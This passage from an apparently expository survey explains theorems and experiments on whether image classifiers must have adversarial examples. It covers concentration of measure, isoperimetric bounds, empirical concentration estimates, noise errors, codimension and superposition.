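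*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, interprets the bound more carefully, as a statement about concentration of measure. It allows that a robust classifier may exist even if current algorithms have difficulty finding it.

A perfect classifier can avoid adversarial examples on the concentric spheres because the two classes never touch, so the boundary can run through the empty space between them. Shafahi and colleagues studied classes spread over the same sphere. Any boundary between those classes has to cross the space where the data lie, so their theorem holds without assuming that the classifier makes mistakes.

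## Must every classifier have adversarial examples?

Like the theorem about the concentric spheres, some later theorems start from a model's errors, but they cover many other kinds of data. Others cover every way of dividing the inputs into classes, including the correct one. All of them depend on how widely the data spread through the space, and they may not apply to a class that occupies a small enough part of it.

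### From a few errors to errors nearly everywhere

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, replaced the sphere with any input space that has a distance and a probability distribution. They use a function α(ε) to describe how strongly such a space concentrates. When a set holding at least half of the probability is expanded to include every point within distance ε of it, α(ε) is the most probability that can remain outside. On a high-dimensional sphere, α(ε) falls towards zero very quickly as ε grows.

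Let *E* be a model's error set. If α(ε₁) is smaller than the error rate μ(*E*), an attacker who can move any input by ε₁ + ε₂ can reach an error from at least a share 1 − α(ε₂) of inputs. The proof takes two steps:

1. Suppose that the expansion of *E* by ε₁ held at most half of the probability. The remaining points would hold at least half, so expanding them by ε₁ would leave out at most α(ε₁). That is less than μ(*E*), so the expanded set would have to contain some point of *E*. But all the remaining points are farther than ε₁ from *E*, which is a contradiction.
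2. The expansion of *E* by ε₁ therefore holds more than half of the probability. Expanding it by a further ε₂ leaves out at most α(ε₂).

This argument needs only an upper limit on α(ε), so it works even where nobody knows which shape grows slowest. The price is looser numbers than an exact isoperimetric inequality gives. Mahloujifar and colleagues list spaces that concentrate, including the sphere, bell-curve data, the cube, and permutations. Another is any list of independent features, with the number of changed features as the distance. For *n* such features and a budget of *b* changes,

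$$\mu(E_b) \ge 1 - \frac{e^{-b^2/n}}{\mu(E)}$$

When the data has 3,072 independent features and the classifier's error rate is 1%, at least 99% of inputs are within 169 feature changes of an error. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that an attacker can also find a nearby error in polynomial time on data of this kind, unless the error rate is extremely small.

Training examples, unlike the pixels of a photograph, are usually drawn independently, so Mahloujifar and colleagues applied the same inequality to attackers who tamper with training data. Suppose a deterministic learning algorithm, trained on 50,000 random examples, has a 1% chance of producing a model that misclassifies a particular test input. An attacker who can see the training set can raise that chance to 99% by replacing at most 679 examples with other correctly labelled ones.

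### A theorem for every division of the sphere

In the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues, the classes spread over a sphere of radius 1 in *n* dimensions, and the classifier gives every point a label. Pick a class whose label covers at most half of the sphere. *V* is the highest density of that class, relative to an even spread over the whole sphere. With probability at least

$$1 - V\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}}\; e^{-(n-1)\varepsilon^2/2}$$

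the classifier either gets a random input from the class wrong or gives a different label to some point within ε of it, measured along the surface. The proof goes like this:

1. The points with other labels cover at least half of the sphere. By the isoperimetric inequality, expanding them by ε covers at least as much as expanding a half-sphere by ε.
2. An expanded half-sphere covers nearly everything in high dimensions. The share it leaves out is at most √(π/8) times the exponential in the formula.
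3. An input is safe only if it lies in the part left out. The class puts at most *V* times as much probability there as an even spread would, so multiplying by *V* gives the largest possible share of safe inputs.

If two classes in 500 dimensions are each spread evenly over one half of the sphere, so that *V* = 2, at least 89% of the inputs from a class are either misclassified or within 0.1 of a point the classifier labels differently. For a distance of 0.2, the share is more than 99.99%.

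The perfect classifier for this problem puts its boundary at the equator between the two halves, and the theorem covers it too. But an attacker who crosses the equator also changes the true label, so the classifier's new answer is correct. Shafahi and colleagues still count this as an adversarial example because they use the corrupted-instance definition, which compares the answer on the altered input with the class of the original. For a perfect classifier, their theorem therefore shows that the classes lie close together, not that the classifier makes mistakes. Because the classes are so close, no classifier can keep its answer constant around most inputs.

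This limits what the theorem can imply about photographs. If people give the same, correct label to every picture within ε of most photographs, then human judgement is a robust classifier. The bound then can't rule out robustness at ε for those photographs, so *V* must be very large.

### How a high density empties the bound

Shafahi and colleagues used a different method for images with pixel values between 0 and 1, which form a cube. If the numbers in a list come from a bell curve, replacing each with its cumulative probability spreads them evenly between 0 and 1. This shrinks every distance by a factor of at least √(2π), or about 2.5, so an inequality showing that half-spaces are the slowest-growing sets for bell-curve data carries over to the cube.

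Let *U* be the highest density of the class, where an even spread over the whole cube has density 1. For L2 changes, the probability that an input is misclassified or has an adversarial example within ε is at least

$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

The published theorem has −2πε² in the exponent, which makes the bound too strong. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out that the proof in the paper's appendix gives the version above.

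The number of dimensions doesn't appear in the formula, but the cube's diagonal has length √*n*, so a fixed ε is a smaller relative change in a larger image. If a class is spread evenly over half the cube, *U* is 2, and at least 98% of its inputs are vulnerable at ε = 1. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, the diagonal is 55.4, so ε = 1 is about 2% of its length.

The bound weakens quickly once a class leaves part of the cube empty. Suppose that a class spreads evenly over a smaller cube, because each of its 3,072 pixel values uses only part of the range from 0 to 1:

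| Part of the range used | *U* | Smallest ε at which the bound exceeds zero |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.15 |
| 99% | about 3 × 10¹³ | 3.0 |
| 90% | about 10¹⁴¹ | 10.1 |
| 50% | about 10⁹²⁵ | 26.0 |

The usual L2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5. If a class never uses the top hundredth of the brightness range, the theorem's bound is uninformative at that budget. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues give the general rule that if a class fits into a volume of *e*<sup>−λ*n*</sup>, the bound becomes informative only when the average squared change per pixel value exceeds roughly λ/π.

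A classifier can be vulnerable even when the bound is empty. Suppose two classes each fill half of the same smaller cube. Stretching that cube to full size makes the theorem apply, with *U* = 2. If the stretch is only 1% or 10%, distances barely change, so the original classes are nearly as vulnerable as the stretched ones. *U* can be the same whether a class lies far from the others or shares a small region with them.

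Real images may also lie on a surface with no volume, which makes *U* infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to each pixel, which gives the data some volume, and applying the theorem to the noisy images. They also note that a model can avoid the theorem's conclusion by answering "I don't know" for most of the cube. An attacker could still push inputs into that region, which would make the model less useful but not wrong.

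### Why the bound is weak for L-infinity

The L2 formula also holds for L-infinity, because an L-infinity ball contains the L2 ball of the same radius. But the greatest L-infinity distance between two images is 1, and typical budgets are 4/255 or 8/255. At those budgets the formula gives a negative number even when *U* is 1.

Shafahi and colleagues have a sharper version that uses the share of the cube the classifier assigns to the class. At 4/255, it guarantees that about 3% of inputs are vulnerable if the class evenly fills half the cube, and about 12% if it evenly fills a thousandth. They argue that such small shares are realistic for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

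No proof could raise the 3% bound much, because a simple classifier attains it. Suppose the true label depends only on whether one particular pixel's value is above 0.5, and the classifier applies the same rule. The attacker succeeds only if that pixel's value is within 4/255 of 0.5, which is true of about 3% of evenly spread images.

A rule that uses the average of all 3,072 values does far worse. That average has a standard deviation of only 0.005, and the attacker can move it by 0.016, so about 99.7% of images are vulnerable. Under L-infinity, the shape of the border between classes greatly affects how many images are vulnerable, and the theorem covers even the most favourable shape.

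On the sphere, the guarantee for L2 also applies to L-infinity, since L-infinity distance is never larger than L2 distance. But the budgets are hard to compare with those for images, because the coordinates of a point on a high-dimensional sphere are so small.

### Enlarging MNIST doesn't lower the limit

Image classifiers for larger pictures are often easier to fool. One possible explanation is that dimension itself limits robustness. Shafahi and colleagues tested this idea on enlarged copies of MNIST, replacing each original pixel with a *b* × *b* block of identical pixels. With *b* = 2, a digit grows from 784 pixels to 3,136 but contains no new information.

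They proved that if every MNIST classifier is vulnerable to L2 changes of length ε on at least a share *p* of a class, then every classifier of the enlarged digits is vulnerable to changes of length *b*ε on at least the same share. The converse is also true. Each direction turns one classifier into another:

- To classify a small digit, enlarge it and pass it to a classifier for large digits. A change of length ε becomes a change of length *b*ε, because each pixel's change now appears *b*² times. Whenever the small change fools the combination, the enlarged change fools the large classifier.
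- To classify a large digit, average each block and pass the result to a classifier for small digits. Averaging reduces a change of length *b*ε to at most ε, so the combination is at least as robust as the small classifier.

The enlarged images also have *b* times the L2 norm, so the necessary change stays the same size relative to the image. In the cube theorem, *U* rises just fast enough to offset the growth in dimension. Under L-infinity, copying pixels doesn't alter the size of a change, so the same argument gives the same ε at every resolution.

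In experiments by Shafahi and colleagues, ordinarily trained networks became much more fragile on the larger digits. Under the theorem, enlarging the digits does not lower the limit on robustness, so the weakness must come from training. After adversarial training, the L2 change that the networks tolerated doubled whenever the image's width doubled, matching the theorem's prediction.

They then compared the 3,136-pixel digits with CIFAR-10, which also has ten classes and nearly as many dimensions. The CIFAR-10 models were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this partly to the greater variety of the photographs, which they expect to lower *U*. They based that expectation on how closely neighbouring pixels resemble each other, and didn't measure *U*. Adversarially training a few networks also can't establish what the best possible classifier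 would achieve.

### Images from a generator

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, avoid the cube by assuming that a generator makes each image *g*(*z*) from a latent code *z* of *d* random bell-curve numbers. If the generator is smooth, with Lipschitz constant *L*, and no class holds more than half of the images, then the share of images whose label changes within a distance η is at least

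$$1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\; e^{-(\eta/L)^2/2}$$

The classifier divides the space of codes into regions, and by the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, most codes lie close to a border between regions. The map from codes to images is smooth, so nearby codes produce nearby images. At η = 2*L*, at least 83% of images lie within η of an image that the classifier labels differently.

The relative size of a 2*L* change depends on *d*, the number of entries in the code. If we rescale images so that their average norm matches that of the codes, a typical image has a norm of about √*d*. With *L* = 1, the change is then about a fifth of the image's norm when *d* = 100, and about a fiftieth when *d* = 10,000.

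The same reasoning gives three further results:

- An attacker who stays among generated images needs at most about twice the distance of one who can leave them, provided that the classifier first replaces each input with the nearest generated image. This agrees with the idea behind purification, but it assumes an exact search for the nearest image.
- Two accurate classifiers share adversarial perturbations. If they disagree on a share δ of images, the guaranteed share of images on which one perturbation changes both answers falls by only 2δ.
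- If the generator only approximates the real images, the guarantee on the average distance weakens by the gap between the two distributions.

Fawzi and colleagues compared the theorem with networks trained on house numbers (SVHN) and CIFAR-10, using a generator with 100-number codes. Each figure below is a perturbation length at which a quarter of the images change label, given as a share of a typical image's length.

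| Attacker | Theorem's upper limit | Ordinary networks | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, generated images only | 0.36 | 0.031–0.033 | not tested |
| SVHN, any image | 0.36 | 0.0039–0.014 | not tested |
| CIFAR-10, generated images only | 0.10 | 0.0048–0.0059 | 0.0083 |
| CIFAR-10, any image | 0.10 | 0.00020–0.00023 | 0.0020 |

The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network has a fiftieth of the robustness that the theorem allows against an attacker who can submit any image, so the theorem doesn't explain why that network is so fragile. Fawzi and colleagues think the limit for images is looser than necessary, because they had to estimate the generator's smoothness conservatively.

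The theorem uses the prediction-change definition, which doesn't refer to the true label, so it also applies to people. If the generator were smooth and its codes long enough, tiny changes to an image would alter what people see in it. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if people resist small changes, no smooth generator with very long codes can describe natural images.

### When a robust classifier can exist

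Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, conclude that a robust classifier can exist only if the data are localized, meaning that nearly all of a class's probability lies in a region of exponentially small volume. They call this property "concentration", which is close to the opposite of the word's meaning in concentration of measure. For example, data spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere concentrate strongly in the measure-theoretic sense but aren't localized.

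Their first theorem makes localization necessary. Put the data in a ball of radius 1 in *n* dimensions, away from its edge. Suppose that some classifier is correct throughout the L2 ball of radius ε around all but a share δ of inputs. Then at least one class has a share 1 − δ or more of its probability in a set of volume at most

$$C\,e^{-n\varepsilon}$$

where *C* is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class. The safe inputs of the class all lie at least ε inside this region. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, which relates the volumes of sets to the volume of their sum, shows that trimming a layer of thickness ε from any region in the ball leaves at most a share (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup> of its volume. With 3,072 dimensions and ε = 0.01, that share is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴.

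Localization is easier to achieve than it appears from this number. A class spread evenly over a ball of radius 0.99 is localized at ε = 0.01, because a ball's volume scales as its radius raised to the power of the dimension. A localized class therefore need not be thin or low-dimensional.

Concentration in a small region isn't sufficient either, because two classes could occupy the same region. Pal and colleagues' second theorem therefore also requires the classes to be mostly separated. Suppose each class has a set that holds all but a share δ of its probability, and at most a share γ of each class lies within 2ε of another class's set. Then there is a classifier that is wrong somewhere within ε of the input for at most a share δ + γ of inputs. It assigns to each class every point within ε of that class's set, except points also within ε of another's. An input that lies in its own class's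 set and more than 2ε from the others can move by ε and still be classified correctly.

The proof doesn't use the volumes of the sets. Separation makes the robust classifier possible, and the first theorem then implies that at least one class must be localized. But neither theorem gives a practical way to find the classifier from training data, and finding it might require too much computation.

### A localized class on the sphere

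Pal and colleagues illustrate the escape on the unit sphere that Shafahi and colleagues used. They choose a pole *P* and place all of class 1 within a distance of 0.1 of it, measured along the surface. Its density at distance *r* from the pole is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sin^{\,n-2} r}$$

A ring at distance *r* has an area proportional to sin<sup>*n*−2</sup> *r*, so the two factors cancel, and a random point of class 1 is equally likely to be at any distance between 0 and 0.1. Class 2 spreads evenly over the rest of the sphere, and each class makes up half of all inputs.

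The density is infinite at the pole, so *V* is infinite and the impossibility result gives no useful bound. A classifier that labels everything within 0.1 of the pole "class 1" makes no errors. An attacker with a budget of 0.02 can change the label of a class 1 point only if it is more than 0.08 from the pole, as a fifth of them are. Almost no class 2 points are close enough to the cap to be attacked successfully, so about 10% of all inputs are vulnerable, regardless of the dimension.

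The isoperimetric inequality still holds for the cap. In 500 dimensions, only about 2 × 10⁻²³ of the cap's area lies more than 0.01 from its edge, but 90% of class 1 lies in that region. Shafahi and colleagues' argument is about area, so it gives a useful result only when a class is distributed closely enough in proportion to area.

The example has limited robustness, since a budget of 0.1 makes every class 1 point vulnerable. Pal and colleagues found that concentrating the two classes around opposite poles makes the classifier between them much more robust. For instance, if the points of each class are equally likely to be at any distance from their pole up to the equator, only about 6% lie within 0.1 of the equator, compared with 97% when the points fill both halves evenly in 500 dimensions.

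### Which attacks without a norm do the theorems reach?

These results don't require a norm, but they do require a distance under which the data concentrate. The number of changed pixels is such a distance if the data spread widely enough through the cube. For a class that evenly fills half of a cube with 3,072 dimensions, Shafahi and colleagues' bound guarantees that changing 150 values is enough to cause an error on at least 99.7% of inputs. The attacker must be able to choose which values to change, so the guarantee doesn't cover a sticker that must stay in one place.

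Geometric arguments also cover attacks that search a generator's latent code. Fawzi and colleagues' theorem needs no smoothness if the attacker's budget limits the change to the code instead of the image. But the generator that Song and colleagues attacked takes the class as a separate input. When they ask for a 3, the right answer is "3" for every code, so the correct classifier has no class boundary to cross and the theorem does not apply. The error-set argument still does. If a model misreads 1% of the codes for a 3, at least half of all codes are within 2.33 of a misread one. For comparison, a typical code of 100 numbers has a length of about 10.

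Fawzi and colleagues left open whether similar limits on robustness hold for perceptual distances. The L2 theorems give a partial answer. If a perceptual distance such as LPIPS never exceeds *K* times the L2 distance, then an adversarial example within L2 distance ε is also within perceptual distance *K*ε. But when a neural network computes the distance, as in LPIPS, *K* may be so large that *K*ε allows very visible changes.

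The theorems do not show that every classifier must be vulnerable to rotation. Suppose the distance between two images is the smallest angle that rotates one into the other, or infinite if no rotation does. A set made up of half of all photographs and every rotated copy of them does not grow when expanded by any angle, so α(ε) never falls below one half. The theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues therefore implies nothing about a model that is right more than half the time.

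The same reasoning applies to Engstrom and colleagues' combined rotations and shifts, and to any other attack that can't turn one half of the images into the other. High-dimensional geometry therefore doesn't make failures under Engstrom and colleagues' grid search inevitable. Training on the worst of ten transformations prevented many of these failures on CIFAR-10.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues (2026) extend the concentration argument to targeted attacks. They conclude that, under mild conditions on the number and size of the classes, the extra distance a targeted attack needs becomes negligible relative to the image as dimension grows. The cube inequality shows why. If the target label covers a thousandth of the cube, at least half of the cube lies within an L2 distance of 1.24 of a point with that label, and 99% lies within 2.17, whatever the dimension. Like the untargeted result,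 this one is weakened by its assumption that the data spread widely through the cube.

Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, replaces the norm with a "perturbation gauge", which measures the size of a change from one input to another, and specifies which paths an attacker may take. An input's vulnerability is the size of the smallest change that reaches the model's decision boundary along an allowed path. Huang separates this from whether a particular attack can find the path. The distinction fits rotation well, since gradient steps failed there and a grid search succeeded. But the theory starts from a given model and assumes that every input has an allowed path to the boundary. A model whose answers don't change under rotation violates that assumption, so the theory can't show that every model must be vulnerable to rotation.

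## Do real images behave as the theorems assume?

The theorems about nearby errors and nearby class borders apply to data that spread widely through their space. Researchers have since measured how widely images spread and found that their spread allows much more robust classifiers than the spheres do. The fragility of real networks therefore needs another explanation, and researchers have proposed several.

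### An error set far from most digits

Gilmer and colleagues ran one of the first tests themselves. All directions on a sphere are alike, so a flat cut that removes 1% of the points is equally close to the rest whichever way it faces. But on MNIST, about 100 of the 784 principal directions account for most of the variation.

They took the direction in which the images vary most and treated every image beyond a flat border across that direction as an error. The region beyond the border is a half-space. They placed the border so that 1% of the training digits lay beyond it, then measured the half-space on the test digits.

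| Error set on MNIST | Share of digits in it | Average L2 distance to it |
|---|---|---|
| Half-space, direction of greatest variation | 1% | 6.59 |
| Half-space, direction of little variation | 0.01% | 0.084 |
| Errors of an ordinary network | 0.7% | 1.3 |
| Errors of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network | 1.4% | 5.0 |

The first row gives a 1% error set on MNIST that is 6.59 away from the images on average, so no theorem can prove that every such set must be closer. The ordinary network's error rate was below 1%, yet its errors were five times closer. Adversarial training moved the errors most of the way to 6.59 while the error rate doubled, so on MNIST a model can become more robust without becoming more accurate. The 5.0 measured for the adversarially trained network is probably too high, because attacks can miss the nearest error.

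Nobody has trained a classifier whose errors form the first half-space. That half-space shows what the geometry of the digits allows, which may be more than a learning algorithm can achieve.

### Measuring concentration

For a chosen error rate α and budget ε, the quantity of interest is the smallest share of inputs that can lie within ε of an error:

$$h(\alpha, \varepsilon) = \min_{\mu(E)\,\ge\,\alpha} \mu(E_\varepsilon)$$

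Every classifier with an error rate of at least α is vulnerable on at least some minimum share of inputs. This minimum cannot be computed exactly, because nobody can search all error sets and a dataset is only a sample. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, therefore estimated it by searching only simple shapes. For L-infinity, they grouped the images into dense clusters, covered the clusters with boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as an error. They proved that this estimate approaches the true value as the numbers of boxes and images grow together. Searching only these shapes can make the estimate too high, and having few images can push it either way. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, for example, the share near an error was 13.7% on the images used for the search and 18.1% on fresh ones.

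*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) replaced the boxes with half-spaces. The distance from a point to a half-space has an exact formula, and a half-space is still a half-space after expansion. The paper tested both methods on Gaussian data for which theory gives an answer of 84.13%. The half-space method found 84.18%, while every set the box method found expanded to cover all the data.

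| Dataset, L-infinity budget | Error rate | Smallest share near an error, boxes | Smallest share near an error, half-spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | about 1% | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5–6% | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | about 5% | 28.8% | 7.3% |

Since the half-space results, Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network no longer appears close to its limit. The box method had suggested it was, because at a similar error rate an attack could push 8.3% of digits into the best box-shaped error set, and attacks fooled the network on 10.7%. On CIFAR-10, the top model on the July 2026 leaderboard made errors on 6.4% of unaltered images and 24.7% of attacked ones, so its error rate doesn't account for most of its weakness to attacks.

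The theorem's conclusion can fail for photographs because their pixels tend to be bright or dark together. Average brightness therefore varies between photographs by much more than a small change to each pixel can alter it. Suppose this variation has a standard deviation of 0.1 and a model misclassifies the brightest 5% of images. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8/255 can raise average brightness by 0.031, so about 9% of images are either already misclassified or can be made so. If images filled the cube evenly, average brightness would barely vary, and the same attacker could cause an error on nearly every image.

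Both studies use the error-region definition, under which a model errs only if its answer is wrong for the altered image. Leaderboards also penalise a model for answering correctly after an attack has changed what the image shows, so the 6.3% is not a forecast of the best possible leaderboard score. Prescott and colleagues note that a classifier with such an error set may or may not be learnable.

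### Errors in random noise

Concentration of measure can still matter around each individual photograph. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, added bell-curve noise to images and compared a model's error rate on the noisy copies with the distance to its nearest error. For a classifier with a flat border, the error rate fixes the distance. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the model misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies, the nearest error lies at

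$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance to the error is 0.23. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise of this strength has a typical length of 5.54, more than 20 times that distance. In three dimensions, its typical length would be 0.17, which is less than the distance.

Neural networks don't have flat borders, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the model erred on 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to the error was close to what the formula predicted. Adversarial training and training on noisy images both increased the amount of noise the models tolerated and the distance to an error. The adversarially trained network departed most from the formula, with errors farther away than predicted.

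The formula is less reliable for a single image. At σ = 0.08, one network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula predicts an error with that label at a distance of 0.246, but an attack aimed at the label found one at 0.189. An attack free to choose any label found an error at 0.024, which the network labelled "indri".

Ford and colleagues also applied the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to the noisy copies. For any model, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), and the five models they tested were close to that limit. The randomness comes from the noise, so the result requires no assumption about how photographs are distributed. But it doesn't cover the clean photograph, which is at the centre of the noise and is not a typical sample from it. It also doesn't explain why networks make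 errors in noise that people can see through.

### The same pictures at higher resolution

MNIST and CIFAR-10 images are small, and the theorems describe what happens as the dimension grows. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore shrank large images to several sizes, which changed the number of pixels but kept the content the same. They used photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, photographs of 30 dishes, and pictures from ten AI image generators, where the task is to identify the generator.

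They first estimated how much of the cube of possible images each class fills. Pal and colleagues had proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class occupies an exponentially small volume. The researchers fitted a box around all the images of a class, with its sides along the class's principal directions, and wrote the box's volume as *e*<sup>−λ*n*</sup>, where *n* is the number of pixel values. A constant λ would already mean that the volume shrinks exponentially with dimension. Instead, λ rose:

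| Average λ per class | 32 × 32 | 48 × 48 | 64 × 64 | 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| Dishes | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| Image generators | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |

For seeds at 32 × 32, the volume is about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷. The cube theorem of Shafahi and colleagues then gives no information. If γ is the average squared change per pixel value, the guaranteed share of vulnerable images is

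$$1 - \frac{e^{-n(\pi\gamma - \lambda)}}{2\pi\sqrt{n\gamma}}$$

Successful attacks typically had a γ between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so πγ was at most about 0.0003. With λ = 0.80, the formula then gives a very large negative number. It becomes positive only when γ exceeds about 0.25, which is enough for an attacker to turn any picture uniform grey.

### How far to trust the volumes

The problems with the box estimate grow with resolution. An image of 96 × 96 pixels has 27,648 values, and a class needs more images than that for its box to have any volume. The seed classes have 300 images each, so the researchers made about 100 altered copies of each image with rotations, crops, filters and compression. They describe this as a numerical device, not a faithful sample of the class.

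With 30,000 images and 27,648 directions, some directions show little variation by chance, which makes the box too thin. For independent draws from a bell curve, this would add about 0.03 to λ at 32 × 32 and about 0.4 at 96 × 96. That is roughly a sixth of the rise reported for seeds. The true effect could be larger, because altered copies of 300 photographs are far from independent.

The box may also miss much of the class. A new image has about a 1 in 15,000 chance of falling outside the range of 30,000 earlier ones in any given direction. If the 27,648 directions were independent, about five in six new images would fall outside the box in at least one of them. Pal and colleagues' definition requires a small set that holds nearly all of a class's probability, and fitting a box to the sample doesn't show that the box holds that much.

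For the cube bound to be useful at 32 × 32 and γ = 10⁻⁴, which is close to the usual L2 budget, λ would still have to be below about 0.0007, a thousandth of the estimate. The trend in λ is much weaker evidence that robust classifiers become easier to build, because copying each pixel of a digit into a block reduces the class's volume to zero but leaves the best achievable robustness unchanged relative to the size of the image. Localization is also necessary but not sufficient for a robust classifier to exist. The researchers did not test whether the classes are separated, which they consider generally intractable for real images.

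### Do attacks get easier?

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues then attacked 192 networks, which combined four designs with four defence options (none, JPEG compression, denoising or adversarial training) on three datasets at four sizes. For each network, they found the average squared change γ that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table shows the most robust network at the smallest and largest sizes. The L2 lengths follow from γ and the number of pixel values.

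| Dataset | γ, 64 × 64 | γ, 400 × 400 | L2 length, 64 × 64 | L2 length, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Dishes | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Image generators | 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The researchers conclude that attacks become easier as dimension grows, and per pixel they do, with γ falling by a factor of 6 to 23. But on every dataset, the attacker has to make a change with a larger L2 length on the larger images. These images have 39 times as many values. If the necessary L2 length had stayed constant, as the cube theorem suggests for widely spread data, γ would have fallen by a factor of 39. If robustness had kept pace with image size, as the best possible robustness does for enlarged digits, γ would not have fallen at all. The measured decreases lie between these two cases.

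The experiment can't separate the effects of input dimension from those of training. The training attack used the same number and size of steps at every resolution, so it may have been relatively weak on large images. The theorems are about the best possible classifier, and networks fine-tuned on a few hundred images per class may be far from it.

The results for targeted attacks loosely fit the researchers' theorem. If the extra difficulty of targeting becomes negligible, the ratio of targeted to untargeted γ should approach 1. From the smallest size to the largest, the average ratio fell from 3.8 to 2.3 for seeds and from 3.6 to 2.6 for dishes, but rose from 3.5 to 3.9 for image generators. The researchers leave open whether the overall trend comes from geometry, the data or the networks.

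### Directions off the data manifold

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) emphasises codimension, the dimension of the input space minus that of the data manifold. Suppose that photographs lie on a 20-dimensional surface in a 3,072-dimensional space. A robust classifier must be right everywhere within ε of that surface, a region that extends in all 3,072 dimensions. The training data lie only on the surface, so they hardly constrain the model in the other 3,052 directions.

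The codimension account conflicts with the error-based one over what makes a model fragile. In Theorem 5.1, nearby errors follow from mistakes on the data, but in the codimension account a model can classify the whole manifold perfectly and still fail just outside it. The quadratic network with every coefficient at 0.99 does this on the two spheres. The spheres are a weak test because each has a codimension of only one. Even so, errors off the spheres were about half as far away as errors on them, so both causes can operate at once.

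Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, compared test errors with adversarial errors on an artificial visual task with practically unlimited training data. Test errors lay near the true border between classes, while attacks found errors almost everywhere. Restricting the attacks to the data manifold removed 90% of the adversarial errors. The rest lay near the true border and resembled difficult test images. Training with random noise, which thickens the manifold, had a similar effect.

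Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the regions that networks assign to each class. They started from random noise and changed it until a CIFAR-10 network classified it as, say, a cat with over 90% confidence. The resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with 10 to 20 for real photographs of one class. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were more robust. The figure of 3,060 is partly due to the method, since the starting noise already varies in every dimension, and images that had barely changed from it would vary in almost as many.

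Salvatore and colleagues also calculated the distance from a random image to an ellipsoid of a given dimension. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises to 3,072, the average squared distance falls from about 500 to about 50. That is still a distance of about 7, or about 14 times the usual L2 budget on CIFAR-10. The calculation supports the idea that large class regions bring errors closer, but it doesn't by itself explain errors as close as the ones attacks find.

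### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that networks rely on patterns that predict the label on ordinary data but that a small perturbation can reverse. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) describes an experiment that supports this. Photographs of dogs, for example, are perturbed until a network classifies them as cats, and are then labelled "cat". A new network trained on data mislabelled in this way does well on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs, so the perturbations must contain patterns that help to recognise real cats.

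On this account, adversarial examples come from patterns that help a network classify the dataset, and a defender has to give up some of those patterns to remove them. This explains why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. The theorem about spheres appears to imply instead that robustness and accuracy rise together. Ford and colleagues point out that both can be true if current networks are still far from the geometric limit, and the concentration measurements indicate that they are. A network far from the limit can trade accuracy for robustness.

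The feature account also depends on high dimensions. In the toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues, thousands of weak features together predict the label well, and an attacker can reverse all of them with tiny changes. With only a few such features, neither the prediction nor the attack would work.

### Superposition

A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap slightly. Suppose the direction for whiskers overlaps by 5% with those of 40 unrelated features. Raising each of the 40 by 0.5 adds 1 to the signal for whiskers, even if the picture contains nothing like a whisker. On ordinary inputs, few features are active at once and the interference stays small, but an attacker can raise all 40 together.

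Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. When the features were rarer, the networks packed in more of them and became more vulnerable. Adversarial training made the networks more robust and led them to use fewer features per dimension. Networks with equal amounts of superposition could still differ in robustness, which suggests that the arrangement of the features also matters.

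The evidence from a real image classifier, ResNet-18, is less direct, because nobody can control or exactly measure superposition there. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a network's internal values using a small number of features. These worked better on more robust versions of the network, as one would expect if those versions packed in fewer features. In the last layer, PGD images activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images did, while one-step attacks barely increased the number.

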